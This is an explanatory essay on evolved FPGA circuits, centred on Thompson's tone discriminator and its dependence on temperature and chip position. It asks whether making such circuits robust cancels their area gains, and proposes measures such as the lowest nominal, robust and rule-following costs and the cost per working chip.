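# Does making evolved hardware robust sacrifice the gains from exploiting physics?

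## Evolved circuits, the digital abstraction and robustness

Evolvable hardware is a branch of electronics in which a search program modelled on Darwinian evolution, rather than an engineer, designs the circuit. The program tries many candidate circuits, keeps the better ones, varies them at random and repeats. Some of the circuits it finds look nothing like an engineer's work, and some are very small because they rely on physical effects that engineers normally suppress. The best-known example is the tone discriminator that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in 1996, which distinguishes a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one.

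Researchers disagree about the value of evolved circuits that exploit the physics of a chip. Some think the rules of ordinary design waste much of what silicon can do. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that engineers adopt those rules to keep their simplified models valid, and that a search which tests real circuits needs neither the models nor the rules. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, wrote of a "mounting waste of potential circuit behavior". Others see no value in a gain that disappears on another chip or at a higher temperature. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), who evolve circuits themselves at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, warned in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* that evolved designs are risky to accept because their behavior outside the tested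 conditions is not predicted. The two sides partly agree, since Thompson and colleagues also wrote that the use of a chip's physical properties has to be traded against sensitivity to variations in them. It remains unclear how much of the gain is left once a circuit has to work reliably.

### Logic gates and the digital abstraction

A digital chip consists of transistors, which act as valves for current. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor controls how easily current flows between two others. In CMOS, the most common chip technology, the simplest logic gate is the inverter, which needs two transistors. One connects the output to the power supply and the other to ground. A low input opens the path to the supply, so the output goes high, and a high input opens the path to ground, so the output goes low.

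The output of this arrangement varies continuously and is not inherently restricted to two values. As the input voltage rises slowly from zero, the output falls along a smooth curve that is nearly flat, then very steep, then nearly flat again. The gain is the steepness of this curve, or how much the output voltage changes per volt of change at the input. In the steep middle the gain is large and the gate is an amplifier. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo describe the CMOS inverter this way and set the limits of the two logic levels at the points where the slope equals −1. Slides from UC Santa Cruz define the normal operating region as the part of the curve where the gain is below one. In that region the gate shrinks disturbances. If the gain is 0.1 on the flat part and 20 on the steep part, a stray 50 millivolts at the input becomes 5 millivolts at the output on the flat part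 and a full volt on the steep part.

Engineers build on that shrinking. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate text, explains the need for the abstraction with the example of a picture sent as a varying voltage, with 0 V for black, 1 V for white and the greys in between. Every processing block adds a small error. A slightly corrupted grey looks like a genuine grey of another shade, so no later block can correct it, and the errors accumulate as the system grows. Digital circuits avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage. Voltages below one threshold count as 0, and voltages above a second, higher threshold count as 1. Between them is a forbidden zone, where a designer may not expect any particular behaviour. Gates must also deliver cleaner signals than they accept. If a gate has to accept anything up to 0.3 V as a 0 but may itself put out at most 0.2 V,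 the wire between two gates can pick up 0.1 V of noise without harm, and this allowance is called the noise margin.

The digital abstraction treats transistor circuits as if they held only 0 and 1, and it is valid only while the circuit follows certain rules. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, each component needs digital inputs, digital outputs, a table that gives the output for every combination of inputs, and an upper limit on its response time, called the propagation delay. Designers may then connect any number of components, provided that no path leads from a component back to itself. The tables determine the whole circuit's behaviour, and its delay is the sum of the delays along the longest path. A loop breaks this reasoning because a gate's output would depend on itself, leaving no order in which to work out the values.

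Voltages also need time to settle, since charge has to flow through resistance to fill the capacitance at the far end of a wire. Meanwhile signals cross the forbidden zone, and inputs that arrive at slightly different moments can cause brief false pulses, or glitches. The usual way to stop these from mattering is a clock, one regular signal for the whole circuit. Registers, which are small memory elements, copy their inputs at each tick and hold them until the next, and feedback is safe as long as it passes through a register. The clock period *T* has to satisfy

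*T* > *t*(delay) + *t*(setup)

for every path from one register to another, where *t*(delay) is the propagation delay of the path and *t*(setup) is the time for which a register's input must hold steady before the tick. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out a happy consequence: when the tick comes, all other switching has died down. If the slowest path takes 8 nanoseconds and the setup time is 2, the period must be about 10 nanoseconds and the circuit runs at 100 MHz. A path that needs only 3 nanoseconds stands idle for the other 5. Asynchronous digital designs do without the common clock, but they put local signals in its place for the same purpose.

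Thompson and colleagues describe real electronic circuits as continuous-time dynamical systems, of which digital circuits are only a subset. Under the digital rules, in-between voltages and the exact timing of signal changes carry no information. The rules also ban loops of gates that contain no register, which can oscillate in complicated ways. Designers treat the charge stored by stray capacitance and the interference between neighbouring wires as noise. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesise that conventional methods stay within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it, so better designs may lie outside those regions.

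The first argument for the rules is practical. Thompson conceded in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) that a human designing without them would need the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in the circuit, at every stage of the work. The rules also protect against disturbances that nobody has measured, though this protection can reduce speed even inside a single gate. In an older type of inverter, a resistor, rather than a second transistor, pulls the output up. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) show that a larger resistor widens the noise margins but slows the charging of whatever the gate drives. The CMOS gate replaces the resistor with a transistor, and slides from the University of New Mexico list a better noise margin among its advantages. A better design may therefore ease a trade-off between speed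 and reliability that holds within one design.

### Reconfigurable chips and evolutionary search

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit can be changed after manufacture, unlike that of most chips. It contains a grid of small cells. Bits in an on-chip memory set the cells' functions and connections, so writing new bits changes the circuit. The Xilinx XC6216, the chip that Thompson used, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell connects to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west, and contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs. Multiplexers (selector switches) set which neighbour supplies each input and which signal leaves the cell on each side, so a cell can pass one signal across while it computes another.

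The chip suits automatic search because a program can load any string of bits without checking it first. No string can damage the chip, because its internal connections run one way only and two outputs can never be connected to each other. The manufacturer designed the cells for digital logic, but they are made of high-gain transistors, and physics determines how they behave when they are wired into loops with no clock.

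The search program is usually a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that represents each candidate circuit as a string of bits. For an FPGA, the string can be the contents of the configuration memory. Thompson used 18 bits per cell, so a block of 10 by 10 cells takes 1,800 bits. That allows 2^1800 different strings, a number with 542 digits, and no computer could try them all.

Gordon and Bentley describe the usual procedure in *Evolving Hardware*. The program starts with a population of random bit strings. It builds or simulates the circuit each string encodes, feeds it test inputs and computes a fitness score, which measures how well the output matches the target. In the common "tournament" form of selection, the program draws two strings at random, copies the one with the higher score into the next generation, and repeats this until the generation is full. It then varies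 the copies through crossover, which cuts two strings at the same random point and swaps everything beyond it, and mutation, which flips each bit with a small fixed probability. Many programs also carry the best string over unchanged. The cycle repeats until a circuit works well enough or time runs out.

The mutation rate needs care. With no mutation the search settles on the best string it already has, and with too much the population loses its gains faster than selection can restore them. For a very large population without crossover, Thompson and colleagues take the critical rate per bit from Eigen and Schuster's work on molecular evolution:

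*m* = ln *σ* / *l*

Here *l* is the length of the string and *σ* is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the average of the rest. The limit depends on the logarithm of *σ*, so it changes rather little with *σ*. Values of *σ* between 2 and 20 give a limit between about 0.7 and 3 mutations per string, whatever the string's length.

A requirement left out of the fitness test has no direct influence on which circuits survive. Evolution is unconstrained if the test scores only behaviour and no rule requires a clock or modules or forbids feedback. Such rules constrain a circuit's form, whereas requiring it to also work when warm constrains its behaviour.

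It also matters whether each candidate is scored in simulation (extrinsic evolution) or on real hardware (intrinsic evolution). A simulator includes only the effects that someone has modelled, and detailed models are slow. A real chip includes all of its physics, but testing on one chip does not distinguish its quirks from properties that all such chips share. Similarly, a circuit evolved in simulation can come to depend on a simplification in the model. Stoica and colleagues report that some designs evolved in simulation did not work on a programmable chip, and some evolved on the chip did not work in simulation.

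### The operating envelope

A circuit's operating envelope (Gordon and Bentley's "operational envelope") is the full range of conditions in which it has to work. Its nominal conditions are the single set used to evolve or simulate it.

Much of the range comes from manufacture. Chips of the same type differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and so do the cells within one chip. Position therefore matters too, because moving a configuration to another corner of an FPGA puts it on different transistors. Temperature alters resistance, capacitance and delay, and according to notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, temperature differences between components affect the voltages at which they switch. The load, meaning whatever the output has to drive, changes how quickly the output can respond. Stoica and colleagues advise testing an evolved gate with copies of itself as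 the load, because the designer may not know a suitable fixed load in advance. The supply voltage also fluctuates, and transistors age in service.

Some requirements are so obvious to engineers that they never write them down, which makes them easy to leave out of a fitness score. For example, a logic gate should work for both slow and fast inputs, in any order. A gate with two inputs has four input combinations but twelve possible changes from one combination to another. A test that steps through the four combinations once covers only three of those changes.

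Engineers cannot test a circuit under every combination of operating conditions. Three values for each of six conditions make 729 combinations, and each one lengthens the fitness test. A conventional designer can check only a selection, because the design rules give a reason to expect correct behaviour in between. As long as every signal path settles within the clock period and every settled voltage stays out of the forbidden zone, the exact delays and voltages do not matter. An unconstrained circuit does not follow these rules, and Stoica and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot reliably assume anything about its performance away from the tested points. This may be slightly too strong, since delays and voltages mostly drift smoothly with temperature. But a circuit with a lot of feedback can change its behaviour abruptly when the drift crosses a threshold, and without an analysis nobody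 knows where the thresholds are. Thompson was more hopeful. He thought that a search that scored each circuit under varied conditions might find one that works across the whole operating range, though he granted that success was not certain.

A circuit is robust if it meets its specification everywhere in the operating envelope. Fault tolerance is a separate property that concerns broken parts. Thompson's *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* describes a fault-tolerant system as one that continues unaffected or degrades gracefully after a defect, and says the conventional way to achieve this is redundancy, the provision of spare parts. In *Untidy Evolution* (2001), Miller and Hartmann write that robustness deals mainly with problems that designers foresee, and fault tolerance with those they do not. Ordinary digital logic is quite robust but has little fault tolerance. Its gates withstand small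 changes in voltage, yet a single wire stuck at 1 can spoil the output of the whole system.

An evolved circuit may have the opposite profile. At practical mutation rates, most of the population differs from the best string by a few bits, and selection does not easily preserve a good string whose near neighbours all fail. Thompson and colleagues infer that evolution will tend to favour circuits that still work after one bit is flipped. Where a flipped bit has the same effect as a broken connection, the circuit gains some tolerance of that fault without being selected for it. They only suggest that the same mechanism might help against ordinary variation between devices. They also call a fault an extreme form of variation, so tolerance of faults and tolerance of variation are not completely distinct.

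### Area, speed and power

Area is the silicon that a circuit occupies, measured in square micrometres or square millimetres on a purpose-built chip and in cells on an FPGA. Elsewhere, engineers count gates or transistors. These measures are hard to convert into one another. One FPGA cell holds a function unit, several multiplexers and the memory bits that set them, so a saving of ten cells can't be converted directly into the number of transistors that a purpose-built version would save.

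Engineers commonly measure a circuit's speed in two ways. Delay is the time from a change at the input to a settled output, usually given in nanoseconds; a single cell of the XC6216 takes less than 5. For clocked circuits, engineers also quote the highest usable clock frequency, 1/*T*. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the figure in an advertisement for a 1.7 GHz processor comes from the timing rule above. That frequency corresponds to a period of about 0.59 nanoseconds. An unclocked circuit has no clock frequency, so its speed has to be compared by delay.

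Power is the energy that a circuit draws per second, in watts. Energy per operation, in joules, is the fairer measure when two circuits run at different speeds. In a CMOS gate at rest one of the two transistors is off, so apart from leakage no current runs from the supply to ground. In the textbook picture, consumption therefore comes mainly from switching:

*P* = *α C V*² *f*

In this formula *C* is the capacitance of the circuit, *V* the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency and *α* the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage by 10% for safety increases power by 21%. An unclocked evolved circuit can deviate from this formula entirely. If its loops oscillate while the output is constant, or its gates stay at intermediate voltages with both transistors partly on, it draws current continuously,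 and even a circuit with very few cells may use a lot of power.

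## What the tone discriminator gained and how it depended on its chip

### The argument for unconstrained evolution

Thompson and colleagues argue that dropping the designer's rules gives the search a much larger set of circuits to choose from. Their argument is more convincing for dropping the clock than for dropping modules, the separate parts of an engineer's design. The biologist Günter Wagner had argued that evolution also needs a kind of modularity, because otherwise a small mutation could upset the whole organism, and Thompson and colleagues left that question open. A larger set of circuits also contains many more useless ones, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a search will reach the good ones.

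Speed was an obvious obstacle because logic gates switch in nanoseconds, whereas a robot's movements take milliseconds or longer. Engineers normally bridge the gap with a slow clock or large capacitors outside the chip. To see whether fast gates alone could produce slow behaviour, Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 gates with fixed, randomly chosen delays of 1 to 5 nanoseconds and let a genetic algorithm connect them to produce a 1 kHz square wave. By generation 40, the best network produced fairly regular spikes at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower than the best random network at the start. It did this by beating, in which two trains of spikes with slightly different frequencies coincide only occasionally and the coincidences form a much slower train. The frequency was still four times too high when the researchers stopped the run to save computer time. The network also depended completely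 on its particular delays, and it did no better than a random network when the researchers gave the gates new random delays.

Evidence from real hardware came from Thompson's (1995) robot controller. The two-wheeled robot had to avoid the walls of an empty arena measuring 2.9 by 4.2 metres. It had one sonar pointing left and one pointing right. Each sonar fired five times a second, and its output stayed high until the echo came back, so the pulse length gave the distance to the nearest object. A conventional controller would time each pulse, pass the two numbers to a central unit that steps through a fixed set of states, and turn the resulting speeds into pulses for the motors. Thompson kept only the central unit, a small memory used as a look-up table, and connected the sonars and motors directly to it. The genetic algorithm set the memory's contents, the clock frequency, and whether each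 signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well, both in a test rig with simulated echoes and in the real arena. One evolved controller that Thompson and colleagues analysed used 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops (one-bit memory elements that change on a clock tick), not counting the clock generator. In control experiments, all three runs failed when every signal had to wait for the clock. Three runs in which no signal could use the clock each produced a robot that recognisably avoided walls, but much less well.

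These controls suggest that the freedom to leave some signals unclocked helped, at least with so little hardware, though three runs of each kind is a small sample. They are weaker evidence about conventional design, because the fully clocked runs also lacked the timers and pulse generators that an engineer would have added. The best controllers still clocked some of their signals, so the benefit came from clocking signals selectively.

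### The experiment

Thompson next evolved a circuit in a 10 by 10 corner of an XC6216, with one input and one output in fixed positions. The output had to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He allowed neither a clock nor a resistor and capacitor to time the input. Either would have made the task trivial, and many people thought it impossible without them. The cells respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Even the high half of the faster wave lasts 50 microseconds, and delaying a signal that long with a plain chain of cells would take at least 10,000 of them. The corner had 100 cells and the whole chip 4,096.

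The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string had twice as many offspring on average as the middle one. It used a crossover probability of 0.7 and made an average of 2.7 mutations per string, near the top of the range that Thompson and colleagues had derived from Eigen and Schuster's formula.

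To score a circuit, Thompson loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst and gave a reading *i*. The fitness was, up to a constant factor,

fitness ∝ | *k*₁ Σ *i*(1 kHz) − *k*₂ Σ *i*(10 kHz) |

where each sum runs over the five bursts at that frequency. The score is therefore highest when the average output differs most between the tones. The vertical bars discard the sign, so it does not matter which tone gives the high output. The constants *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973 differ by less than 1%, but the difference was necessary. Thompson set them so that a circuit which merely connected its input to its output scored zero. Without this correction, such circuits earned a small score from slight frequency effects in the integrator, and the search got stuck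 on them. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had also failed. The search needed a measure that rewarded very small improvements.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms in between. The two levels later swapped, and at generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope. The last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Each circuit took five seconds to test, so testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about 14.5 days. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

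Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program held the output of one randomly chosen cell after another at 0 or 1, retested the circuit each time, and released the cell if performance fell. When the effects were too small for the automatic test, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He found 32 cells that he could not hold constant without harming performance. A few of these had no path to the output. The output of one of them was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit's performance.

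### How the circuit works

The circuit was hard to analyze. Layzell (1998), Thompson's colleague at Sussex, pointed out that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. Thompson and Layzell still explained most of the circuit.

They first drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The diagram contained several loops without a clock, so it was not guaranteed to describe the circuit correctly. But many of the gates were of types such as AND and OR, where one input can settle the output whatever the other input is, and a high input to the circuit fixed enough of them to break most of the loops. The diagram therefore clearly predicted that those parts of the circuit would stop changing within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay still until it fell again. One further loop, which holds the output, could keep a constant value during this time.

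Measurements agreed with the prediction, which made the circuit's behaviour very puzzling. The output changes only after the input falls, and it reaches the correct level within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit needs only a single pulse. It responds to how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone, and ignores how long it was low. So something on the chip carries information about the pulse's length while no logic signal is changing.

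Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity and found none. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They brought at least one signal from every loop out to a pin and saw no change. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to observe at a pin, and it caught none. A digital simulation with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances settled within tens of nanoseconds, as the real circuit did, but never discriminated between the tones. A copy of the circuit made from separate multiplexer chips did not work either.

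The circuit's first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. It had the same logic diagram as its parent, which could not tell the tones apart. The mutations had changed only details that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. In the final circuit, one group of cells begins to oscillate slightly differently after long and short pulses, and the rest of the circuit turns the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood how the circuit produces the steady output well enough to simulate it. They guessed that the difference in oscillation arises because an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm this.

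The cells with no path to the output mattered for a simpler reason. They lie on or next to the routes that signals take between the groups of cells, and affect the delays on those routes. Changing the delays in the simulation caused similar faults.

Circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then switch to a different mode of behaviour, which a five-second test would miss. Thompson and Layzell's analysis led them to consider this very unlikely here, because every high half-cycle forces the circuit's logic back into the same state. But until someone knows what stores the length of the pulse, how much that effect varies between chips or temperatures can only be measured, not calculated.

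### Was it smaller than a conventional circuit?

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, but conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He did not build a conventional circuit for comparison. The fitness score did not reward small size, and Thompson suggested that the core may have been small because a string survives mutation more easily when fewer of its bits matter.

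A conventional tone discriminator without an external clock would need to make its own, usually with a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverting gates. Each change travels round the loop, comes back inverted and triggers the opposite change, so the loop never settles and produces regular ticks. *Towards Power Characterization of FPGA Architectures To Enable Open-Source Power Estimation* (2023) describes a ring oscillator on a modern FPGA, with an AND gate that switches it on and off. In the conventional discriminator, a counter would count the ticks while the input is high. If the count passes a threshold before the input falls, the tone is 1 kHz.

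If each cell adds a delay of 5 nanoseconds and the wires add none, a ring of three cells ticks every 30 nanoseconds, because a full cycle takes two trips round the loop. The high half of the 10 kHz wave lasts about 1,670 ticks and that of the 1 kHz wave about 16,700. A 14-bit binary counter sets its top bit at tick 8,192, or after 246 microseconds, which falls between the two. The top bit then stops the ring so the counter cannot overflow. When the input falls, an output memory copies the top bit, and after a short delay the counter returns to zero.

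The total number of cells depends mainly on how many each bit of the counter needs. Every cell of the XC6216 contains a flip-flop, which Thompson did not use during evolution. If each flip-flop can feed its own cell's logic, be clocked by the previous bit and accept a direct reset signal, one cell per bit is enough. Without the flip-flops, each bit can be built from two cells wired as selector switches with feedback, plus a third cell to reset them.

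| Part of the rival circuit (estimate) | Cells, using built-in flip-flops | Cells, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | 3 | 3 |
| 14-bit counter | 14 | 42 |
| Gate that starts and stops the ring | 1 | 1 |
| Output memory | 1 | 2 |
| Delay before the reset | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 50 |

These paper designs assume that a signal can cross a cell without requiring extra cells, so a real layout would probably need a few more. The evolved core has 32 cells. By this estimate, it is about a third smaller than the design without flip-flops and about 50% larger than the design with them. The comparison without flip-flops is fairer to evolution, since the search had none to work with. But the design with flip-flops is the relevant comparison for silicon area, because flip-flops take up space in every cell whether or not a circuit uses them. The discriminator was a remarkable result for a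 search that started from random bits, but it does not establish that evolution saved area.

The rival would also tolerate a lot of variation. Its threshold stays between 50 and 500 microseconds as long as the delay per cell is between about 1 and 10 nanoseconds. Real chips of the same type vary much less than that. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that one hand-made ring oscillator ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four copies of a modern FPGA, a spread of about 6%. The design can tolerate so much variation because the two tones differ by a factor of ten, and a counter can use that difference without any extra cells.

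### Temperature and position

The evolved circuit had some margin too. At the temperature of the experiment, with the chip's case at 31.2 °C, Thompson found that the output was steadily high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it flickered between the two levels. The two test tones, which were actually 10.4 and 1.04 kHz, were well outside this band.

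He then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, the circuit handled the 10 kHz tone correctly, but its output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. Between these extremes, the circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, the range the population had experienced during evolution.

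The failure was therefore gradual. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a well-known collection of anecdotes, overstates it by describing a circuit that worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature. Still, a range of 10 °C is far too narrow for most uses. Warming the chip by 12 °C more than doubled the upper edge of the flickering band, from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz. This drift did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit had no time reference except its own components. But gate delays normally change by only a few per cent over such a range, so the circuit probably relied on something more sensitive to temperature. Leakage currents rise steeply with temperature and would fit the guess about a slowly charging capacitance, though this is speculation.

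Thompson also tested whether the circuit depended on its exact place on the chip. He loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same FPGA, and the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there. When he let evolution continue in the new region, the population recovered perfect performance after 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing. He then moved the new population back to the original region. Its best circuit also lost fitness, but a different member worked perfectly.

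Because the score is an average, a 7% loss can mean that the output is at the wrong level for several per cent of the time, which an engineer who needs a steady output would count as a failure. However, the population already contained a near-perfect circuit for each place, so the dependence on position was easy to correct. Thompson did not report any single configuration that worked perfectly in both. He and Layzell later found that transfer to another chip of the same type also degraded performance, but they did not say by how much. Thompson went on to evolve circuits on several chips at once to deal with this problem.

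### Replications on modern chips

For about two decades these experiments were hard to repeat, because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series and other manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Work resumed after hobbyists decoded the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used this chip to build an open-source platform for evolving circuits without a clock. They evolved the configuration of 96 logic blocks, each connected only to its eight neighbours and limited to one logic function with two inputs.

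Their main test, which came before any tone discriminator, was to evolve an oscillator with a fixed target frequency, a task Thompson had also studied. The search reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, but even on the chip it evolved on, the oscillator's frequency was unsteady and strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz.

The circuit's behaviour depended as much on temperature as on the individual chip. Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped. After they refrigerated it at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had almost warmed up again. In both cases, normal behaviour returned at the normal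 temperature.

These failures are more severe than any Thompson reported, but the experiments differ too much for a fair direct comparison. The temperatures were more extreme, and an oscillator has to hit one exact frequency, whereas the tone discriminator only had to separate two frequencies that were far apart. The transfer result also comes from a single circuit, which was already unstable.

The hand-made ring oscillator is a more useful comparison. It also has no clock and consists of a loop that digital design rules forbid, yet it ran at nearly the same frequency on all four chips. So breaking those rules does not by itself make a circuit fragile. The ring depends only on the total delay of many similar cells, which varies little from chip to chip. The evolved oscillator could depend on any quirk of one chip, because its fitness was tested only on that chip.

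In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator. The public page of their platform, *BitstreamEvolution*, lists tasks that reward a pulse frequency or a varying voltage, but no tone discrimination. However, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a discriminator evolved on an iCE40 after the researchers had mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one. The repeat was valuable because nobody had identified the effect that stored the pulse length in the original, so a much denser chip from another manufacturer might have offered nothing comparable. The new circuit may work by a different mechanism. The researchers also managed over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches, which makes it more practical to score each circuit on several chips or at several temperatures.

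## How to define and measure the cost of robustness

A conventional circuit usually differs from an evolved one in two ways. It works over a wide range of temperatures and on every non-defective chip, and it follows design rules that the evolved circuit ignores. If the conventional circuit is larger, the extra area may come from the reliability, the rules, or both.

### Three lowest costs

To separate the two causes, fix a specification, an operating envelope, a chip technology and a measure of cost, such as cells or square micrometres. Then define three quantities:

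- C0 is the lowest cost of any design that meets the specification in nominal conditions.
- CR is the lowest cost of any design that meets it everywhere in the operating envelope.
- CF is the lowest cost of any design that meets it everywhere in the operating envelope and also obeys a given set of design rules.

It follows that

C0 ≤ CR ≤ CF

Adding a rule can only remove candidates, so every design that counts towards CF also counts towards CR. Every design that counts towards CR also counts towards C0 if the nominal conditions lie inside the envelope. The lowest cost in a set can't be less than the lowest cost in a set that contains it, so under that condition C0 ≤ CR ≤ CF.

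The argument should use the same measure of cost throughout. Area is easy to compare because, unlike delay and energy, it does not change with temperature. For delay and energy, a comparison should use nominal figures for both designs or worst-case figures for both. Comparing one circuit's delay at 25 °C with another's at 85 °C would count a slowdown that affects both circuits against only the second.

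The cost of robustness is the increase from C0 to CR, while the increase from CR to CF comes from the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C0 is 30 cells, CR is 36 and CF is 54. Robustness then adds 20% to the smallest nominal design and the rules add 50% to the robust one, so the conventional design is 80% larger than the smallest nominal one. Attributing the whole 80% to robustness would overstate its cost by a factor of four.

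CR is by definition the lowest cost at which a circuit can work across the whole envelope, so anyone who needs such a circuit can't avoid the increase from C0 to CR. The increase can be zero, if the lowest-cost nominal circuit also works everywhere else in the envelope. Widening the envelope's temperature range can raise CR or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, so a figure for the cost of robustness means little unless the envelope is stated with it.

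The term "price of robustness" comes from optimisation. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, studies linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. If the numbers in the constraints are uncertain, the solution that is best for the expected numbers may break a constraint when the true numbers differ slightly. Protecting against every number taking its worst value at once is safe but makes the solution much worse. Bertsimas and Sim let the user choose how many numbers in each constraint may take their worst values together, a limit they call Γ. The price of robustness is how much worse the protected solution is than the unprotected one.

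The same idea applies to a signal path. If a path has ten cells that each normally need 5 nanoseconds and 6 at worst, the nominal delay is 50 nanoseconds, and full protection means allowing 60, which is 20% more. If Γ is 3, the designer allows 53 nanoseconds, which is 6% more, and accepts some risk that more than three cells are slow. Bertsimas and Sim have an easier problem than circuit designers. They start with a list of the uncertain numbers and their ranges, and a computer can then find the best solution exactly, whereas nobody can compute C0 or CR for a circuit of useful size.

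### What the design rules pay for

The step from CR to CF is avoidable in principle. Žaloudek and Sekanina's *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator* gives a small example from conventional design. A four-input circuit outputs 0 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Built from ordinary gates, it takes 16 transistors, six for each of two AND gates and four for a NOR gate. A designer who wires the transistors directly needs only eight. The smaller circuit is still ordinary CMOS and works as dependably as the gates do, so a rule that allows only whole gates adds transistors without making the circuit more reliable. The rule does not quite double the number of transistors needed, because three NAND gates and an inverter do the same job with 14.

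Other rules do help with reliability. Gordon and Bentley distinguish two ways to get a circuit that works beyond its test cases. The designer can use knowledge of what such circuits are like to constrain their form, or use knowledge of how they behave to constrain their behaviour and let the search find the form. Their example of the first is work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, where researchers evolved logic in a simulator and banned feedback. Without feedback, exact gate delays can't affect the settled output, so a circuit that was correct in the simulator would also be correct on any chip of that model within its rated conditions.

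If the constraint is on behaviour alone, all the evidence that a circuit works has to come from tests. A logic circuit with 80 inputs has 2^80 input combinations, and trying a million of them per second would take about 38 billion years. Testing only some of the combinations can fail even for a small circuit. Gordon and Bentley report that Miller and Thomson tried this when evolving a circuit to multiply two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 input combinations. The resulting circuits were wrong on the untested combinations, even when Miller and Thomson drew new test cases for every generation.

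So engineers differ over whether the rules are worth following. Jason Lohn, who led evolvable hardware research at NASA's Ames Research Center, described two schools in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). Engineers in the first accept a black box as long as it does what it should, while those in the second need to understand what is inside. An engineer in the first school would accept a design at CR, but one in the second may insist on a design at CF. The first engineer still has to test that the box works, and a count of cells doesn't include the testing time.

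The rules also let people design circuits they could not design otherwise. According to Gordon and Bentley, digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation, but people can design digital circuits for far more complex computations. For a processor with billions of transistors, CR may well be much lower than CF, but the gap makes no practical difference if nobody can find the design that reaches CF.

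### Cost per working chip

A count of cells makes a fragile design look cheaper than it is, because it ignores the chips on which the design fails. If a manufacturer has to throw those chips away, the fairer figure is

cost per working chip = cells per chip / fraction of chips that work

Suppose one design has 32 cells, like the core of the tone discriminator, and works on 20% of chips, while a second has 45 cells and works on all of them. (The fractions are invented, since Thompson did not measure one.) The first design uses 32 / 0.2 = 160 cells per working chip and the second uses 45. If each is the smallest design of its kind, the cost of robustness is 13 extra cells in the design, or 41%, but the robust design saves 115 cells per working chip. The smaller design uses fewer cells per working chip only if it works on more than 32/45 of the chips, or about 71%.

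Including the cost of testing makes the fragile design look even worse. If testing a chip costs as much as five cells, the figures become 185 and 50. Needing several working copies on one chip is also a problem. If a chip needs ten working copies, and each has an independent 20% chance of working, only about one chip in ten million is good. The real figure would be less extreme because neighbouring copies share many of their chip's properties. A rejected chip can also still be useful. An FPGA on which one circuit fails can hold a different circuit, so the only waste is the time spent finding one that works.

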